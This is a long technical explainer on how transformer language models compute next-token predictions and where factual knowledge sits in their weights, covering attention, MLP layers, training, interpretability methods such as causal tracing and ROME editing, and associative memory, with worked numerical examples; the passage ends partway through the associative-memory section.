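# How transformer language models store and retrieve information, and what their answers reveal about their weights

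## What happens inside a transformer when it answers a prompt?

A transformer language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes, for every entry in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that the entry comes next. Repeatedly picking an entry, adding it to the text and running the program again produces sentences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of such models, notes that ChatGPT and Claude are built on them.

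A language model learns facts through training on a very large body of text, which adjusts billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model's predictions are good. Anything the model can later supply about France or photosynthesis without a search engine has to come from those numbers. Readers need a fairly exact picture of the computation to understand how the weights store information, how a prompt leads the model to retrieve some of it, or how much they can infer about the weights from the resulting text.

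*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. An encoder processed the source sentence, and a decoder wrote the translation. Many later language models, including GPT-3, keep only the decoder, which predicts each piece of text from what comes before it. The short prompt "The capital of France is" uses every part of the decoder.

### From text to vectors

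A tokenizer, a small separate program, splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from the vocabulary. It most likely splits this prompt into five tokens, one per word. The vocabulary of *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a model designed to run on a user's own device, has 202,048 entries, and the model stores a list of 6,656 numbers for each entry. This list is a vector called the token's embedding. The embedding table alone contains about 1.34 billion parameters.

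From here on, each of the five positions carries its own vector up through a stack of layers, 52 of them in Muse Glimmer. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and an MLP part (for "multi-layer perceptron"), which works on one position at a time. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running vector the residual stream and described it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all the layers communicate through it. Written out, the vector after layer ℓ is

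h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + (Attn_2 + MLP_2) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

where h_0 is the embedding and each other term is what that part of that layer added. (The formula leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the vector along the way.) Because the end result is a sum, a researcher can ask how much each component put into it, and much of the research on model internals depends on that.

Elhage and colleagues also considered a transformer with no layers. It would have to predict the next token from the current one alone, so the best it could learn is a table of which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Such a model would answer our prompt using only the word "is", because it could not bring in information from the earlier positions of "France" and "capital".

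### Attention

Attention does the carrying. A layer contains many attention heads that run in parallel, and each head applies the same formula with its own weights:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Each head multiplies the residual stream at a position by three weight matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. A key works roughly like the label on a folder, a query like a search term, and a value like the folder's contents. Q, K and V are matrices that stack the queries, keys and values of all positions, one row per position. Kᵀ is K with its rows turned into columns, so QKᵀ is a table of the dot products of every query with every key. The dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results; it is large when they point the same way. The number d is the length of a query or key. Softmax turns each row of scores s₁, s₂, … into positive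 weights that add up to 1 by replacing each sᵢ with e^sᵢ and dividing by the row's new total. Multiplying these weights by V gives a weighted average of the values for each position.

In a decoder, a mask sets the attention score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight zero. Each token can therefore draw only on itself and the tokens before it.

The sum is easy to do by hand if the prompt has only three tokens, "capital", "France" and "is", and each vector has only two numbers. Suppose the last position, "is", has the query (1, 2). All the numbers are invented.

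| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √2 | e to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.71 | 2.03 | 0.18 | (1, 0) |
| France | (1, 1) | 3 | 2.12 | 8.34 | 0.73 | (0, 1) |
| is | (2, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (1, 1) |

The exponentials add up to 11.37, and dividing each by that total gives the attention weights. The head's result at "is" is 0.18 × (1, 0) + 0.73 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (1, 1) = (0.27, 0.82), which is mostly the value from "France". Another matrix converts this short vector back to the full width of the residual stream, and the head adds it to the stream at "is", so that position now carries information about France.

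Without the division by √2, "France" would have received 0.84 of the weight instead of 0.73. The division matters more for longer vectors. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. At d = 128, the size in Muse Glimmer, undivided scores would typically be about 11 above or below zero. The softmax would then give nearly all the weight to a single token, and its slope would be close to zero, leaving training with little to guide its small corrections.

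Elhage and colleagues stress that a head does two separate things. Its queries and keys determine which positions it takes information from, and its value and output matrices determine what it copies from them. Apart from the mask, nothing in the formula depends on word order. If "capital" and "France" were swapped in the table, "is" would receive the same average. A transformer therefore needs an extra signal of position, which the original design provided by adding a pattern of sines and cosines to the embeddings.

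### MLP layers and the choice of a word

After attention comes the MLP layer. In the original design it is two matrices with a simple nonlinear step between them:

MLP(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁) W₂ + b₂

Here x is the vector at one position, W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, and b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants. W₁ turns x into a longer vector, going from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the 2017 model. Each number in the longer vector is a neuron. The max(0, ·) step sets negative neurons to zero, and W₂ returns the vector to its original length.

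If the MLP layer receives the vector (0.27, 0.82) from the attention example and its constants are zero, a neuron whose weights in W₁ are (−1, 2) has the value −0.27 + 1.64 = 1.37. The layer then adds 1.37 times that neuron's row of W₂ to the residual stream. A neuron with weights (1, −1) has the value −0.55, which the nonlinear step sets to zero, so it adds nothing. An MLP layer therefore makes many conditional additions, where each neuron adds a multiple of its row of W₂ only if the input vector points far enough in the direction of its W₁ weights. Without the nonlinear step, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix, and the additions would no longer be conditional.

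Muse Glimmer uses a newer MLP variant with three matrices and 19,968 neurons per layer. Its dimensions imply that about 20.7 billion of the 25.2 billion parameters in its layers are in the MLPs, and the rest are in attention. That is one reason to suspect that MLP layers hold much of what a model has learned, and Barez and colleagues credit them with retrieving facts as well as transforming features.

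After the last layer, the model uses only the vector at the last position to predict the next token. A final matrix turns that vector into one score, or logit, for each of the 202,048 vocabulary entries, and a last softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose there were only three possible tokens, "Paris" with a score of 6, "located" with 4 and "a" with 3. Their probabilities would be 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Depending on its settings, the program either draws a token at random in those proportions or takes the most likely one. It then appends the token to the prompt and repeats the process. One common setting, temperature, is a number that divides the scores before the softmax. At a temperature of 2, the probability of "Paris" drops to 0.63, although the model itself is unchanged.

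### Weights, activations and text

A transformer's weights are its matrices and tables. They are the same for every prompt, and answering a question doesn't change them.

The activations are everything the model computes on the way through: the residual stream at each position, the queries, keys and values, the neurons. These are specific to the prompt. The embedding of "is" never varies, but a few layers up, the vector at "is" in "The capital of France is" differs from the one in "The capital of Italy is", because attention has mixed in different neighbours. When the run ends, the activations go. (Software does keep old keys and values in memory while a conversation lasts, but only to avoid computing them twice.)

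The output text is one sample from a probability distribution. In the invented example, about one run in six would continue with something other than "Paris". A user who reads a single continuation sees neither the distribution nor the weights that produced it.

### How far current models differ

Language models still largely follow the 2017 transformer design. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka compares GPT-2 from 2019 with models from 2024 and 2025 and remarks on how similar their structure still is. Most models now encode position by rotating queries and keys, let groups of heads share keys and values to save memory, and use gated MLP layers like Muse Glimmer's.

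The change that most affects storage is the mixture of experts. It replaces the single MLP in a layer with many, called experts, and adds a router that selects a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts per layer and uses nine at a time, so each step uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters. Raschka says this design is popular because a larger total lets a model absorb more knowledge in training while each step still takes little compute. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a total of 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active.

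Some designs from 2026 change the architecture more. DeepSeek-V4 keeps the transformer but widens the residual stream into parallel streams (four, according to Raschka's *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures*). *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) brings back a form of encoder and decoder and puts 196 billion parameters in a separate component, Engram, which Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* describes as a memory. The gallery also lists GLM-5.4, which runs 28 of its 78 layers twice.

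These departures affect how widely older findings apply. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) warns that most tools for studying a model's internals assume a single residual stream and do not apply directly to models with several. A result from a plain model with a few billion parameters is good evidence about that model, but only suggests what might be true of the largest current ones.

### How training sets the weights

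Before training, the weights are random numbers, so the predictions are effectively random too. Pretraining then feeds the model text. At every position, the model computes a probability for the token that comes next in the text, and the training program takes the negative logarithm of that probability as the error. If the next token is "Paris", the error is 0.17 when the model gave it a probability of 0.84, and 4.6 when the model gave it 0.01. The program works out which way to shift each weight to reduce the error, then shifts them all a little. DeepSeek repeated this over more than 32 trillion tokens for each of its V4 models.

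Training links "Paris" and "France" in the weights because doing so lowers the model's prediction error on text that mentions them. The link is stored in the same matrices as everything else the model learned from the corpus, and no step in training stores a separate record that Paris is the capital of France.

Pretraining produces a base model, which can only continue text. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may answer, or it may continue with "What is the capital of Spain?", because the question could also come from a list of quiz questions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. For V4, DeepSeek first fine-tuned copies of the base model on examples of good responses, each copy in one field such as mathematics, coding or following instructions. It then used reinforcement learning, which makes responses more likely when a scoring system rates them highly. Finally,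 it trained a single model to match the output probabilities of all these specialists.

Post-training changes the model's weights, so the same prompt then produces different probabilities. The assistant answers the question in a certain tone and under certain rules, and it refuses some requests that the base model would have continued. These changes in behavior don't show whether post-training also rewrites the facts stored in the model, and finding out requires a way to examine its internals.

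### Four ways to look inside

Probing is the least demanding method. A researcher runs many prompts through the model, saves the activations from one layer, labels each prompt with some property (such as whether the country is in Europe), and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. If the classifier succeeds on prompts it was not trained on, the information is present at that layer. This doesn't show that any later layer uses the information, because a network may carry information that has no effect on its output. Barez and colleagues therefore count probing as evidence about mechanism only if an intervention supports it.

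Activation patching tests how a model's internal activations affect its output. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model continues with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it continues with "Rome". The researcher runs both prompts and saves the activations, then reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing the activation at one layer and position with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to cause the change. Repeating the swap for every layer and position maps where the information that distinguishes the two prompts is located during processing.

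Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, used patching to study how post-training affects a model's handling of facts. They asked models from two families, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to label statements as true or false. The statements came in pairs such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied activations from the true statement's run into the false one's to map the places where this could change the answer to "TRUE". In the Llama family, the maps for the base model and its post-trained version were almost the same, with correlations of 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. The comparison is coarse because Du and colleagues first set effects in the weaker half of the range to zero, but it does show that the strongest effects stayed in the same places.

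They then patched activations between the two models. Activations from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained model, but the reverse often failed, which suggests that post-training kept the old representations of facts and added new ones. By contrast, an activation pattern linked to refusing requests had changed. On this evidence, post-training changes how a model responds much more than the facts it stores, at least at this size.

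Ablation switches a component off. The researcher replaces the output of an attention head, a neuron or a whole layer with something uninformative and checks what the model can no longer do. If "Paris" disappears from the answer, the component helped produce it. Researchers variously use zero, the component's average output or its output on an unrelated prompt as the replacement. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of a vision network, cites work showing that this choice affects the result. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the component played no part, because another part of the network may do the same job.

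In steering, a researcher adds a vector to the residual stream while the model runs. The vector is usually the difference between activations under two contrasting conditions, as in *Negative Before Positive* (2026). For example, a researcher could average the activations over prompts about France, subtract the average over prompts about Italy, and add the difference while the model processes "The capital of Italy is". If "Paris" becomes more likely, that direction can influence the output. The model may not use the direction this way in a normal run, however, because adding a vector can cause effects that never occur otherwise. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), the effects of steering also depend heavily on the layer, the strength and the prompts, and a vector that improves one behaviour may make the text less coherent.

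A probe shows that information is present, patching and ablation can show that the model uses it, and steering provides evidence somewhere between the two. Even patching can mislead, such as when the transplanted activation makes no sense in its new context. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reserves the phrase "strong evidence" for cases where patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, and the effect recurs on held-out examples.

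### Three claims about one word

If the program prints "Paris", the most modest claim is that whatever connects France with Paris was stored in the weights, not supplied by the prompt. A prompt that already contained "Paris" would not support this claim, since attention can copy a word from earlier in the text.

The claim that a prompt can expose what the weights hold requires separate evidence. A correct completion of "The capital of France is" supports that claim only for that wording. The same model might fail to complete "Paris is the capital of" because different tokens produce different activations, even though the weights are the same.

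A model's answer does not always show what the model believes, if it believes anything. The boldest claim about the answer "Paris" is that the model in some sense believes Paris is the capital of France. But if the prompt first asks for a scene from a novel in which France is ruled from Lyon, the model will very likely answer "Lyon". The weights are the same for both prompts, so at least one of the answers is no guide to the model's beliefs.

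## Where are facts stored, and how does a prompt bring one out?

A model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" has to get the link between France and Paris from somewhere among its billions of weights. Between 2020 and 2023, several research groups developed what became the standard account, in which MLP layers store facts and attention carries the requested one to the end of the prompt. Later experiments support part of this account, but they also make it hard to identify a single layer that stores a particular fact.

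### MLP layers as memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading an MLP layer as a long list of entries, one per neuron. Each entry has a key and a value. The key is the neuron's set of weights in the first matrix, and its dot product with the incoming vector x measures how well the input matches. The value is the neuron's set of weights in the second matrix, and the layer adds it to the residual stream in proportion to the match. Leaving out the constants, the layer computes

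MLP(x) = max(0, x · k₁) v₁ + max(0, x · k₂) v₂ + …

where kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of neuron i. In the earlier worked example, the neuron that reached 1.37 has the key (−1, 2), and the layer adds 1.37 times its value.

The earlier MLP formula puts the vector to the left of the matrix, so the keys are the columns of W₁ and the values are the rows of W₂. Some papers, such as *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024), put the vector on the right, which makes the keys rows of the first matrix and the values columns of the second. The keys and values of an MLP layer are weights, so they can contain only what training put there, whereas those of attention are activations.

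To find out what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and picked 160 of its 65,536 neurons at random. For each neuron, they found the 25 sentence beginnings in the training data that best matched its key and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key. Keys in the lower layers mostly matched wording, while keys in the upper layers matched topics. For example, a key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows.

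They then passed each value through the model's final matrix, as if it were the output of the last layer, to see which words scored highest. In the upper layers, up to 3.5% of values gave the highest score to the word that actually followed the text that best matched their key. That rate is low, but well above the 0.0004% expected by chance. For one neuron in layer 15, the highest-scoring word was "each", and the key matched the beginning of a sentence, which ended with "bees and wasps resemble".

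These are patterns of phrasing and topic, not facts such as the capital of France. The neurons also rarely act alone. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the word ranked highest by the layer's combined output was not the top word for any individual neuron.

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022), Dai and colleagues looked for the neurons that express individual facts. According to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), they picked out neurons that seemed to express a given fact, then raised or lowered their activations to check that the model expressed the fact more or less strongly. Hase and colleagues point out that this check doesn't show whether changing some other part of the network would have worked just as well.

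### Tracing a fact through the layers

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that runs the model three times on the same prompt. One prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle".

In the first run, the researchers save all the activations. In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so that the model loses track of which building the prompt is about and "Seattle" becomes unlikely. The third run has the same noise, but the researchers restore one activation, at one layer and position, to its value from the first run. The resulting gain is that activation's indirect effect:

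indirect effect = P("Seattle" with noise and one activation restored) − P("Seattle" with noise)

Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the MLP layers' contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with up to 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

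Meng and colleagues inferred that MLP layers in the middle of the network take in a vector that identifies a subject and add what the model has learned about it, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. Because causal tracing concerns activations and their claim about storage concerns weights, they then tried to change a fact by changing weights.

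### Rewriting a fact

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) alters the second matrix, W, of a single MLP layer. Here a key is the whole pattern of neuron activations k that a subject produces, rather than the weights of one neuron, and W turns this key into a value v = Wk.

To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers first average the layer's neuron activations at the last token of the name over many short texts, which gives the key k\*. Then they search for a value v\* that makes "Paris" likely when the layer outputs it, while barely changing how the model continues "The Space Needle is a". Finally, they replace W with

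Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. The matrix C, which the researchers estimate from Wikipedia, describes how keys are distributed in ordinary text. Including it limits the damage to other stored associations.

An example with two neurons shows how this works. Let C be the identity matrix, so that it drops out, and let k\* be (1, 0). Suppose that W turns k\* into (2, 0), which makes "Seattle" likely, and that the value for "Paris" is (0, 3). Then Λ is (−2, 3), and the edit adds it to the first column of W. A subject with the key (0, 1) keeps its old value because the second column hasn't changed. A subject with the key (0.6, 0.8) receives 0.6 of the change, so the model may start to place it in Paris too.

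On a standard test with 10,000 records, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time after a ROME edit. Meng and colleagues also built a harder dataset, CounterFact, in which the edits insert false statements that the model would not have seen in training. ROME's edits carried over to new wordings without changing answers about similar subjects, while competing methods achieved only one of the two. These results looked like good evidence that the model stored the fact in the edited layer.

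### From a name to an answer

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied how a stored fact reaches the output. Its account is easiest to follow on the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which a model should complete with "German". The prompt comes from *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026).

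Attention in the early layers first gathers information from the whole name at its last token. In "Angela Merkel", only the last token can attend to the full name, because the mask stops each token from attending to later ones. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised example in which the vector at "Jordan" combines several features, and the MLP layer then adds "plays basketball" in response to that combination.

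Early MLP layers then add attributes to the vector at that last token. For Merkel, these might include Germany, politics and the German language. Geva and colleagues looked for such attributes in GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J by passing the vector through the model's final matrix and reading off the 50 most likely words. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the words for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Tony" and "Stark". The words for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Bangkok" and "Buddhist", so the layers add loose associations as well as facts.

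To measure this, the researchers counted how many of the 50 words appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly half. When they set the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero at the last token of the name, the share fell by about 88%. Doing the same to the attention output lowered the share by less than 30%.

Attention also brings information about the requested relation, "mother tongue", to the final position, "is". Attention in higher layers then uses this information to extract "German" from the vector at "Merkel". Geva and colleagues tested this by blocking the final position's attention to certain words over a range of layers. Blocking attention to the name in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the effect occurring in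 earlier layers.

In 68.2% of the prompts given to GPT-2 XL, the model's eventual answer scored higher than every other word in at least one attention layer's update at the final position. In the vector at the name in the prompt, the same answer ranked about 1,000th on average, so attention did more than copy the most prominent attribute from that vector.

These steps depend on word order. In the Merkel prompt, the relation comes first, so the vector at "Merkel" can already include information about "mother tongue". In "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", it can't, because the relation comes after the name. Hochman and colleagues cite evidence that in this second order, attention and MLP layers at later positions can also supply facts. According to *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026), later studies found that several mechanisms contribute additively to recall.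 The stages above are the main contributions, but a particular prompt may depend more on others.

### Tracing and editing disagree

If an MLP layer stores a fact, it ought to be a good place to rewrite it. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they used causal tracing to measure the importance of nine of the model's 28 layers, then applied ROME at each of those layers separately. They scored an edit by how much of the possible gain it achieved:

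rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

where P is the probability of the new, false answer before or after the edit. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.99 scores 0.97 / 0.98, or about 0.99.

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with stronger traces tended to be slightly harder to rewrite (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

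The 94.7% is probably largely due to the last layer, because ROME averaged above 96% at every other layer. That leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

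ROME can therefore rewrite a fact at a layer where tracing finds little sign of it. Hase and colleagues hypothesize: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit at layer 6 may add enough support for "Paris" to outweigh the other layers' support for "Seattle". A successful edit at layer 6 doesn't show that "Seattle" came from there.

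This removes much of the support ROME seemed to give the storage claim. It weakens the case for causal tracing less, and Hase and colleagues still consider tracing a reasonable way to find where activations carry information about a fact. They argue that tracing and editing answer different questions, and that researchers shouldn't use success at one to confirm the other. They worked with short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, and caution that larger models may behave differently.

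### Several paths to the same answer

Hochman and colleagues asked how many layers a model needs to process a name before it can produce the right attribute. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36. For each model, they selected 2,000 CounterFact prompts with one-token answers that the model got right.

Their first operation, lock, takes the vectors at the name from the output of one layer and feeds them unchanged into every later layer, so that the model can't process the name further. If the model still answers "German", the layers up to that point were enough to process the name. The earliest such layer was 4.61 on average for Llama and 7.97 for Qwen, though for some facts it was as late as layer 20.

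The second operation, isolate, tests which of those layers the model needs. It uses a second prompt with a different answer, such as "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". The researchers choose a set of layers as a candidate path. The first layer on the path receives the embeddings of "Angela Merkel", and each later layer on the path receives the output of the one before it. The layers in between receive activations from the Bill Gates run. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need the layers in between to process Merkel's name.

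A search then skips as many layers as possible at each step without changing the answer. In the example for the Merkel prompt, jumping from the embeddings to layer 5 produced "English", the answer for Gates. Jumping to layer 4 kept "German", and the search could then skip to layer 8.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean path length, counting the embedding layer | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
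| Prompts with a different, alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Mean length of alternative paths | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Mean layer where alternative paths end | 13.93 | 18.06 |

No single layer was enough for most facts. Paths skipped layers much more often in Qwen than in Llama. Two thirds of Llama's paths used every layer up to their endpoint, and the average path skipped only 0.7 layers.

To find alternative paths, the researchers continued the search past the layer where the first path ended. In about four out of five cases, they found another set of layers that produced the right answer, usually deeper in the network. For about a third of the prompts, they could also join the beginning of one path to the end of the other and get the correct answer. When they repeated the search without the Bill Gates activations, path lengths hardly changed, but the alternative paths ended several layers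 later, so their exact depth depends on the method.

The vector at the end of a path was also not always enough. When the researchers gave it to all the later layers but used Bill Gates activations for everything before, Llama failed on 44.5% of prompts and Qwen on 56.05%. In those cases, later tokens also needed information from the name at earlier stages of processing.

Hochman and colleagues conclude that knowledge is spread across multiple layers, and that the usual view that facts are stored in specific MLP layers is "simplistic and misleading". They also suggest why tracing and editing results don't match. An edit may work because it intervenes at a necessary step in processing the name, whether or not the fact is stored there.

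Their results are strong evidence for several processing steps, but weaker evidence for where the fact is stored. By their own definition, a layer can belong to a path because it supplies part of the answer, prepares the name for a later layer, or converts the answer into a usable form. A path of five layers could therefore contain one that supplies "German" and four that do other work. The method also treats each layer as a unit, so it can't separate the MLP's contribution from attention's.

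Hochman and colleagues say they don't know whether the model uses these alternative paths through deeper layers to process a name in a normal run, or whether the paths are leftovers from training that work only when a researcher forces the computation through them. There may also be more paths than they found, because their search doesn't try every combination of layers.

### The request and the answer

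An activation can affect the answer either because it contains the answer or because it contains the request that determines which fact later layers retrieve. In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) call the first case content and the second routing, and try to measure them separately.

They asked Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct questions such as "Which continent is Kenya located in?" and recorded the vector at the end of each question. They averaged the vectors for countries on the same continent to get directions for content. For routing, they took the difference between the vectors for two countries, such as Kenya and China, and removed the parts along the content directions and along a direction linked to choosing between items listed in a prompt. They then deleted or reversed the routing part of a vector and compared the effect with that of random changes of the same size.

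The routing direction distinguished the two countries correctly at all 36 layers, but changing it measurably affected the answer only at layers 28 to 36. A probe could therefore have read the request from the first layer, long before there was any sign that the answer depended on this direction. Even at layer 32, where the effect was largest, deleting the direction only narrowed the correct answer's lead. Reversing it made the model rank the other country's continent above the correct one on 15 of 96 questions.

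The content was still forming when routing began to matter. The vector was closer to the correct continent than to the alternative on 69.8% of questions at layer 21 and on 96.9% at layer 28. These layers are much later than the ones Hochman and colleagues found, but one study looked at the name and the other at the end of the question.

Wei and colleagues then compared Qwen with Llama and Gemma models of similar size. They used prompts that name two countries and ask about the first or the second, and they fitted a single routing direction for all the country pairs. On 24 new pairs, deleting this direction did less damage in later layers than in earlier ones in all three models, while deleting the content remained harmful. They call this a handoff, meaning that the model comes to depend less on the request and more on the answer as the answer forms.

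The evidence for the handoff is uneven. In Llama, the early routing effect wasn't reliable when the researchers refitted the direction on slightly different data, and they found no sustained range of layers where routing mattered. In Gemma, the routing and content effects partly overlapped. In Qwen, a routing direction fitted separately to each pair of countries still affected the answer in the late layers. But deleting it made a change about five times as large as deleting the shared direction did, so either the direction or the size of the change could explain the effect. The handoff therefore applies to one way of measuring the request, and late layers may still depend on other information about it.

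The content directions were more consistent. A vector that Wei and colleagues fitted on answers like "Africa" also shifted answers like "African" in all three models, so it represented more than one specific word. But when the prompt assigned made-up code words to the continents, the same vector worked for only one of the 11 code lists that the models could use correctly without it. All of these experiments concern countries and continents, so they are a narrow basis for a general account of retrieval.

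### What "stored in the MLP layers" still means

Some facts appear to be stored in the attention weights, although the standard account is that attention moves information. In 2023, Geva and colleagues examined the matrices that determine what each attention head copies. In 30.2% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, they found a head whose weights linked part of the subject's name directly to the answer. In GPT-2 XL these links were spread over 150 heads, and the most frequently involved heads contained hundreds of them.

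Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, argued that some models store many of their facts in early attention layers. They compared 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 facts that the model could complete correctly. In causal tracing, early MLP layers stood out in most GPT and Llama models. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention layers also had large effects.

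Their next test gave a different result. They restored a good activation in a noisy run but held one type of component at its noisy output. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, holding the most important MLP layers at their noisy output removed 83.6% of the benefit of restoring the activation, while holding the most important attention layers removed only 8.3%. The pattern was similar in the other three models they tested this way.

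Choe and colleagues suspected that this method underestimates attention, because information can bypass a blocked attention layer. So they set the output of five consecutive layers to zero at the last token of the name and counted how many of the model's top 50 words still related to the subject. In Qwen, blocking early attention caused a large drop, and they considered this result more reliable.

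Blocking early attention could hurt recall even if every fact were stored in the MLP layers, because early attention also combines the parts of a name. Without it, the vector at "Merkel" contains nothing about "Angela", so the MLP layers receive the wrong input for their lookup. Choe and colleagues list differences in how models split names into tokens as a possible cause. Model family also doesn't reliably predict which component recall depends on. In the same test, Llama 3.1 8B depended on early MLP layers and Llama 3.2 3B on early attention.

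*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) offers some indirect support for the MLP account. It traces which components of OLMo-7B contributed to factual answers at 40 points during pretraining. The share of attention heads involved grew from about 11% to 41%, and many heads changed roles, especially those that served individual answers. The MLP layers were more stable. This would make sense if they held the facts while attention adapted around them, but a stable role doesn't show what a component's weights contain.

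*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) still describes the work on finding and editing facts as strong evidence that MLP layers store facts, but the results of Hase and colleagues weaken the evidence from editing. The best remaining support is the finding that a name's vector loses most of its related attributes when early MLP layers stop contributing to it. This supports the claim that these layers, as a group, supply much of what a model can recall about a subject. It doesn't show that a particular layer or neuron stores Merkel's mother tongue, or rule out that attention weights also store some facts.

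Even this claim rests on limited evidence. Most of the experiments used short CounterFact prompts and facts that the model already completed correctly, and none of the models had more than 14 billion parameters. The models also had ordinary MLP layers. In a mixture of experts, the router selects which MLP weights process a name, so the same fact could be retrievable in one context and not in another.

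If many layers contribute to one fact, each layer must also contribute to many facts. The two-neuron example in ROME shows that when two subjects have overlapping keys, changing the weights for one also changes the output for the other.

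## How can a fixed set of weights hold so many facts and concepts?

Overlapping keys make it hard to change one fact without affecting others, but they also allow a matrix to hold many more facts than there are numbers in a key. A simple model called an associative memory shows how.

### A matrix as a memory

An associative memory stores pairs of vectors, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, by adding up one matrix per pair:

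W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ

Each vᵢkᵢᵀ is a table of every entry of vᵢ times every entry of kᵢ. Looking something up means multiplying W by a query q:

Wq = Σ vᵢ (kᵢ · q)

The result is a sum of all the stored values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. Suppose every key has length 1 and the keys are orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of any two different keys is zero. Then the query kⱼ gives vⱼ a weight of 1 and every other value a weight of 0, so the memory returns exactly vⱼ.

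For example, let the key for France be (1, 0) and the key for Italy (0, 1). Let the values be (1, 0, 0) for Paris, (0, 1, 0) for Rome and (0, 0, 1) for Madrid. Storing France with Paris and Italy with Rome gives a matrix with the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Multiplying it by the key for France gives (1, 0, 0), which is exactly the value for Paris.

A two-number key leaves no room for a third perpendicular direction, so the key for Spain has to overlap the others. If it is (0.6, 0.8), storing Spain with Madrid changes the last row of the matrix to (0.6, 0.8). The lookups then give these scores:

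| Query | Paris | Rome | Madrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| France (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Italy (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
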